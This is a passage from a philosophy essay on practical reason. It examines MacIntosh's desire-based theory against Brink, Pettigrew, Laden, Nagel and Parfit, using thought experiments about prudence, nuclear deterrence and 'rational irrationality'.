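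Brink's advice is sensible only if there is a way to tell which ideals are better, and that requires a standard of merit independent of what people want. MacIntosh says that on a Humean view nothing has objective value. Without such a standard, Brink can't say which of the nobleman's ideals is reasonable.

The appeal to personal identity is also weaker than it looks. Brink argues that a momentary self can't be the one whose interests count, because it doesn't last long enough to act or be compensated. This is a good objection to basing reasons on a present self's interests. But MacIntosh bases them on present desires, which can be about anything, including the person's old age or what happens to her family after she dies.

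Shemmer makes a related point against David Sobel, who also argues from identity over time. My birthday ten years from now will be mine, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. Similarly, the fact that a future desire will be mine doesn't settle whether I should act on it now.

### Giving weight to past and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a company whose chief executive keeps changing. Whoever is in charge at the moment decides on behalf of all the person's past, present and future selves. She uses her present beliefs about how likely each result is, but values each result by a weighted average:

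U(result) = Σ αᵢ × uᵢ(result)

Here uᵢ is the utility that the self at time i gives to the result, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Weighting present and future utilities answers MacIntosh's argument about films and houses. Suppose that the young man gives films a utility of 10 and a house 4, and that at fifty he will give films 1 and a house 9. With equal weights, films score 5.5 and the house 6.5, so he should save. If his present utilities have a weight of 0.6 and his future ones 0.4, films score 6.4 and the house 6, so he should spend the money on films. Either way, he has a single, non-circular ranking. MacIntosh's view has the same result as putting all the weight on the present.

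The averages make sense only if a utility of 9 means the same at twenty as at fifty. The version of decision theory MacIntosh uses doesn't guarantee this, because it sets the top of each ranking at 1 and the bottom at 0, however much the person cares. Pettigrew accepts that he needs a common scale and devotes a chapter to how to get one.

The result can also depend on how finely someone describes her options. Pettigrew gives an example in which he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. When he treats becoming her parent as one outcome, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When he treats Sophie being an introvert and Sophie being an extrovert as separate outcomes, adopting scores 0. This is because his utilities would change as he learned more about her, and the finer description includes those changes in the average. He argues that he can deal with this problem, but it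 is a real drawback in a theory meant to guide decisions.

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves with whom one shares more memories, beliefs or values. The young nobleman could therefore give little weight to the landowner he may become. But Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how people set their weights, and the limits he does find are closer to moral requirements. This puts him closer to MacIntosh than to Brink on whether prudence is rationally required, even though his method allows future desires to count directly.

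Past desires can count too. Pettigrew compares them to the wishes of a grandmother who gave up many of her interests to educate her granddaughter. The granddaughter may let those wishes tip her decision about going to university, even though her grandmother has died. Similarly, a person may give weight to what an earlier self wanted, especially if she has benefited from that self's sacrifices. According to MacIntosh's note about the last rational value, a past desire would also be able to guide someone now, but only because she had no good reason to give it up.

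### Prudence as integrity

Laden (2009), in *The trouble with prudence*, objects to treating prudence as managing a series of selves at different times. He finds this picture in both Nagel and Parfit, although they disagree about what prudence requires. He argues that the picture makes imprudence look like a theoretical mistake, such as failing to see that the future is real, and so doesn't explain why being prudent is difficult. A smoker may know that she will one day be seventy and still find it hard to stop.

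Laden instead describes prudence as integrity. Different parts of a person last through time, and she has to hold them together in a way that lets her reason. This suggests a criticism of MacIntosh's career example. The woman who treats her coming desire for children as a force of nature is planning around part of herself. She might do better to ask how a wish for children could fit with her current ambitions.

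MacIntosh could answer that his rule already connects a person's desires, because each new desire has to be acceptable by the standard of the earlier ones. But that answer doesn't help with a desire that will come whether or not her present values favour it. Integrity gives her a reason to take the coming desire seriously, but it doesn't determine which career she should train for.

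## Whether reasons can be timeless

MacIntosh also attacks Nagel's view that reasons are timeless. According to Yarnell, the 2003 chapter argues against it using self-effacing desires, such as Moira's wish for a short sentence. The 2001 article gives the full argument and takes its main example from nuclear deterrence.

### A deterrence case

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose the bluff. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He expects such cases to be rare, because bluffing usually works, but notes that writers on nuclear strategy often say only a real intention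 will deter.

MacIntosh changes the example so that it concerns desires instead of intentions. The leader of the United States wants as little harm as possible. The Soviet Union will probably attack unless she comes to want to retaliate against an attack, even if the harm she caused would prevent nothing.

Suppose that without this desire the chance of an attack is 90 per cent, and that an attack would kill half of humanity. With the desire, the chance falls to 5 per cent, but she would then retaliate and everyone would die. The expected losses, as shares of humanity, are:

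- **Without the desire:** 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- **With the desire:** 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

So if she wants as little harm as possible, she should come to want to retaliate. With these death tolls, this is true as long as the desire brings the chance of an attack below 45 per cent. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating will kill the surviving half of humanity and save nobody.

### The argument against timeless reasons

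In the 2001 article, MacIntosh uses this case to argue that Nagel's theory contradicts itself:

1. It is good that as little harm as possible happens, so the leader has a timeless reason to bring this about.
2. Nobody acts without wanting to, so she should want as little harm as possible.
3. If a desire is rational, it is rational to do whatever best serves it.
4. What best serves her desire is coming to want to retaliate, so she should come to want this.
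5. Pointless killing is bad, and on Nagel's theory a desire is rational only if its object is good. So she should not come to want to retaliate.
6. Nagel's theory therefore implies both that she should form this desire and that she shouldn't.

MacIntosh holds that a true theory of reasons can't give contradictory advice, and concludes that reasons can't be necessarily timeless. For any desire, there could be a situation in which giving it up served it best. He allows that someone who never faced such a situation could rationally keep the same desires for life, but says that this would be luck.

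### One ranking for all acts

MacIntosh describes the contradiction as a failure of monotonicity, the condition that a gambler breaks if she wants to win but also likes long odds. He takes the core of the condition to be that a single ranking must settle which acts are rational, and he applies it to any theory with two standards for the same act. On his reading, Nagel judges acts by whether they serve desires for good things, and desires by whether their objects are good, so both standards apply to the act of forming a desire.

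This extension is only partly justified. A theory would be useless to the leader if it gave her two opposite instructions and no way to choose between them. But the gambler's two preferences both rank bets, whereas the judgment that a desire has a bad object doesn't yet rank any acts. Two standards can also work together if one has priority. For example, the rule "want good things, unless wanting something else would do more good" has two parts but gives the leader a single instruction.

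MacIntosh is also less strict about people than about theories, since he lets us assess the choices of someone whose desires are only partly in order. A defender of Nagel could ask for the same allowance, arguing that timeless reasons settle most choices even if they conflict in a few strange cases.

### Three replies on Nagel's behalf

One reply is that desires and acts have separate standards. The desire to retaliate is irrational because its object is bad, but forming it is rational because that prevents an attack. MacIntosh answers that the standards can't be kept separate. If the leader must act to reduce harm, and can do so only if she wants to, then she must want to reduce harm. So she should both keep that desire and replace it with the desire to retaliate. This conflict remains even if forming a desire isn't itself an act, because seeing a hypnotist or taking a pill to form one is.

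But on this account she needs the desire only as a means to reducing harm. In the deterrence case, keeping it raises the expected loss from 5% to 45% of humanity. I find it hard to see why she must still keep it once it has become the worse means.

Another reply appeals to externalism, the view that people can have reasons that don't motivate them. If externalism is true, the leader can have a reason to reduce harm no matter what she wants. MacIntosh answers that a reason leads to action only through some motivating attitude. If she ought to act on the reason, she ought to have that attitude, but she could be in a situation where she would do more good by losing it.

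The defender can also leave attitudes out and judge acts directly by their results. MacIntosh replies that behaviour counts as an act only if the person does it for a reason, which means seeing it as worth doing. Even if a mere tendency to produce good results were enough, preventing a disaster might require someone to give up that tendency.

MacIntosh thinks this also works against philosophers who hold that beliefs about what is good can move people to act. This is the least convincing extension of his argument. As he accepted in his 1992 paper, beliefs have to fit the evidence, so the leader's belief that retaliation is bad doesn't become irrational just because losing it would be useful.

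### Making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a better defence of Nagel. Parfit imagines that an armed robber breaks into his house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The robber will probably kill them all anyway, to avoid being identified. Parfit takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children, and so asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit says that taking the drug was rational, but that what he does under its influence is still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality".

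Parfit has another example that is closer to deterrence. Two people live on an island, and one enslaves the other by repeatedly threatening to blow them both up. The slave turns himself into someone who always ignores threats and lets the other man know, which should end his slavery. But the other man forgets and threatens to set off the bomb unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Becoming a person who ignores threats was a good bet, but Parfit thinks it was irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut when the slave knew that refusing would kill him.

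David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a policy of deterrence, it must also be rational to do what the policy requires. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that the policy doesn't require anyone to retaliate. The intention deters the enemy, and if it works, nobody retaliates. We can therefore approve of forming the intention and still think carrying it out would be irrational.

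The same point applies to desires. Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes two kinds of reason for having a desire. Object-given reasons come from facts about what we want, such as the fact that an ordeal would be painful, while state-given reasons come from facts about our having the desire, such as its good effects. If he knew he would be tortured tomorrow, he might be better off wanting to be tortured, because he could look forward to it. This could make it rational to give himself the desire, but it would still be irrational to want torture for its own sake.

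Parfit adds that a state-given reason for having a desire is better understood as a reason to want and try to have it. In the deterrence case, then, the leader has a strong reason to make herself want to retaliate, but no good reason to retaliate. These claims are consistent because making herself want to retaliate only changes her, while retaliating would kill people.

MacIntosh considers a version of this reply in the 2001 article and says it doesn't help, because the leader still has one kind of reason to form the desire and another kind to reject it. But this assumes that a bad object gives her a reason not to form the desire, even when forming it will save lives. Parfit can deny this, because the badness of retaliation counts against forming the desire only to the extent that she might act on it, and the figure of 0.05 already includes that risk.

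Nagel might not have welcomed this defence. Kavka quotes him as saying that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because someone who was justified in doing so would be preserving it. Kavka answers that a person may do nothing wrong by starting a process, such as re-education, that later makes her less virtuous. Nagel's remark is about morality rather than rationality, but to use Parfit's reply he would need a similar distinction between an act and its later effect on the agent.

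### Whether all justification of desires is practical

MacIntosh proposes dropping the second standard. In the 2001 article, he writes that "all desire-justification is pragmatic". He holds that forming or having a desire can be rational or irrational in particular circumstances, judged by the desires the person has at the time, but that the desire itself can't be. He suspects that no desire would be rational in every possible situation or irrational in every one.

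He had already applied this idea to deterrence in *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991). There he agrees with Gauthier that it is rational both to intend to retaliate and to do so, but rejects Gauthier's argument, as he did for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Like Moira, the leader should change her preferences. If the attack comes, she will then retaliate because she now wants to.

In note 38 of the 2001 article, MacIntosh says that this still leaves room for Parfit's rational irrationality, but in a different form. Suppose that someone will certainly frustrate your desires unless you take a pill that may make you act against them. You should take it, because it gives you some chance of getting what you want. If it then makes you act against the desires you have at that time, your act is irrational, even though you had good reason to take the pill. The pill might also make you form a new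 desire that sets back the ones you already have, which would also be irrational.

So MacIntosh can agree with Parfit about some of the drugged man's behaviour. In the 2001 version of the robbery, Parfit burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. He is acting against a desire he still has, so MacIntosh would also call this irrational. But suppose that wanting to destroy the manuscripts would drive the robber away, and Parfit came to want to destroy them for that reason. On MacIntosh's theory, it would then be rational to burn them. Parfit could say that it was still irrational, because there is nothing good about burning them.

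MacIntosh's account is attractive because it allows a leader who responds correctly to her situation to stay rational throughout. Parfit, by contrast, accepts that people sometimes can't avoid acting irrationally. In the robbery, it would be irrational not to take the drug, and taking it leads to irrational acts. But MacIntosh's account has a serious drawback, since it implies that if deterrence fails, a fully rational leader who had wanted as little harm as possible will kill everyone who is left.

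MacIntosh also says he sees no other way to resolve the conflict between the two standards. But if Parfit is right that they apply to different things, there is no conflict. MacIntosh may still be right that desires have no standard of their own, but the deterrence case doesn't prove it.

### Changing goodness or changing reasons

MacIntosh thinks his argument leaves Nagel with two options. One is to say that goodness itself changes. When the leader ought to want to retaliate, retaliation becomes good for her. She can then want what is good and also form the desire that will prevent an attack. But then what is good depends on the person and the time, and so do reasons based on goodness. MacIntosh accepts this option, though he admits that most philosophers won't. It is hard to believe that killing the rest of humanity could become good because wanting to do it was useful.

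The other option is that goodness stays the same but what a person has reason to do can differ from what is good. Timeless reasons determine what the leader should want at first. After that, her desires determine what she has reason to do and what she may come to want. MacIntosh concludes that, except for a person's first desires, the timeless theory becomes the same as the desire theory. Even first desires may not be an exception, because if wanting something bad from the start would produce more good, perhaps the leader should start by wanting it. Reasons would also vary between people, since some might face self-effacement situations that others do not.

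A defender of timeless reasons might say that they could still give an agent new desires later. MacIntosh answers that they could add desires only about things her first desires didn't rank, and that desires with such gaps couldn't have settled what she should do. He makes an exception for desires that nothing can help or harm any longer. But his own condition of completeness requires her to rank only the results she thinks her acts could have. So her desires could settle every choice she has in January and still leave gaps about choices that first come up in June.

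The collapse also depends on treating the leader's desires as her reasons. Nagel can say that her reason is always to reduce harm, and that this reason supports different desires in different circumstances. Similarly, a doctor who always aims to cure her patient may prescribe a drug one week and stop it the next. MacIntosh would reply that the timeless reason no longer guides the leader once she wants to retaliate. That is true, but a reason can still apply to someone it no longer motivates. Parfit makes a similar point about theories of rationality, which can be true even if they imply that everyone should believe a different theory.

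Even if the collapse argument works, it has little effect on Nagel's everyday examples. MacIntosh accepts that if people never faced self-effacement situations, they could have timeless reasons to keep the same basic desires throughout their lives. The traveller who will want to speak Italian in June isn't in such a situation. Nobody will improve her trip if she stops wanting it to go well, so Nagel can still say she has a reason to enrol in January.
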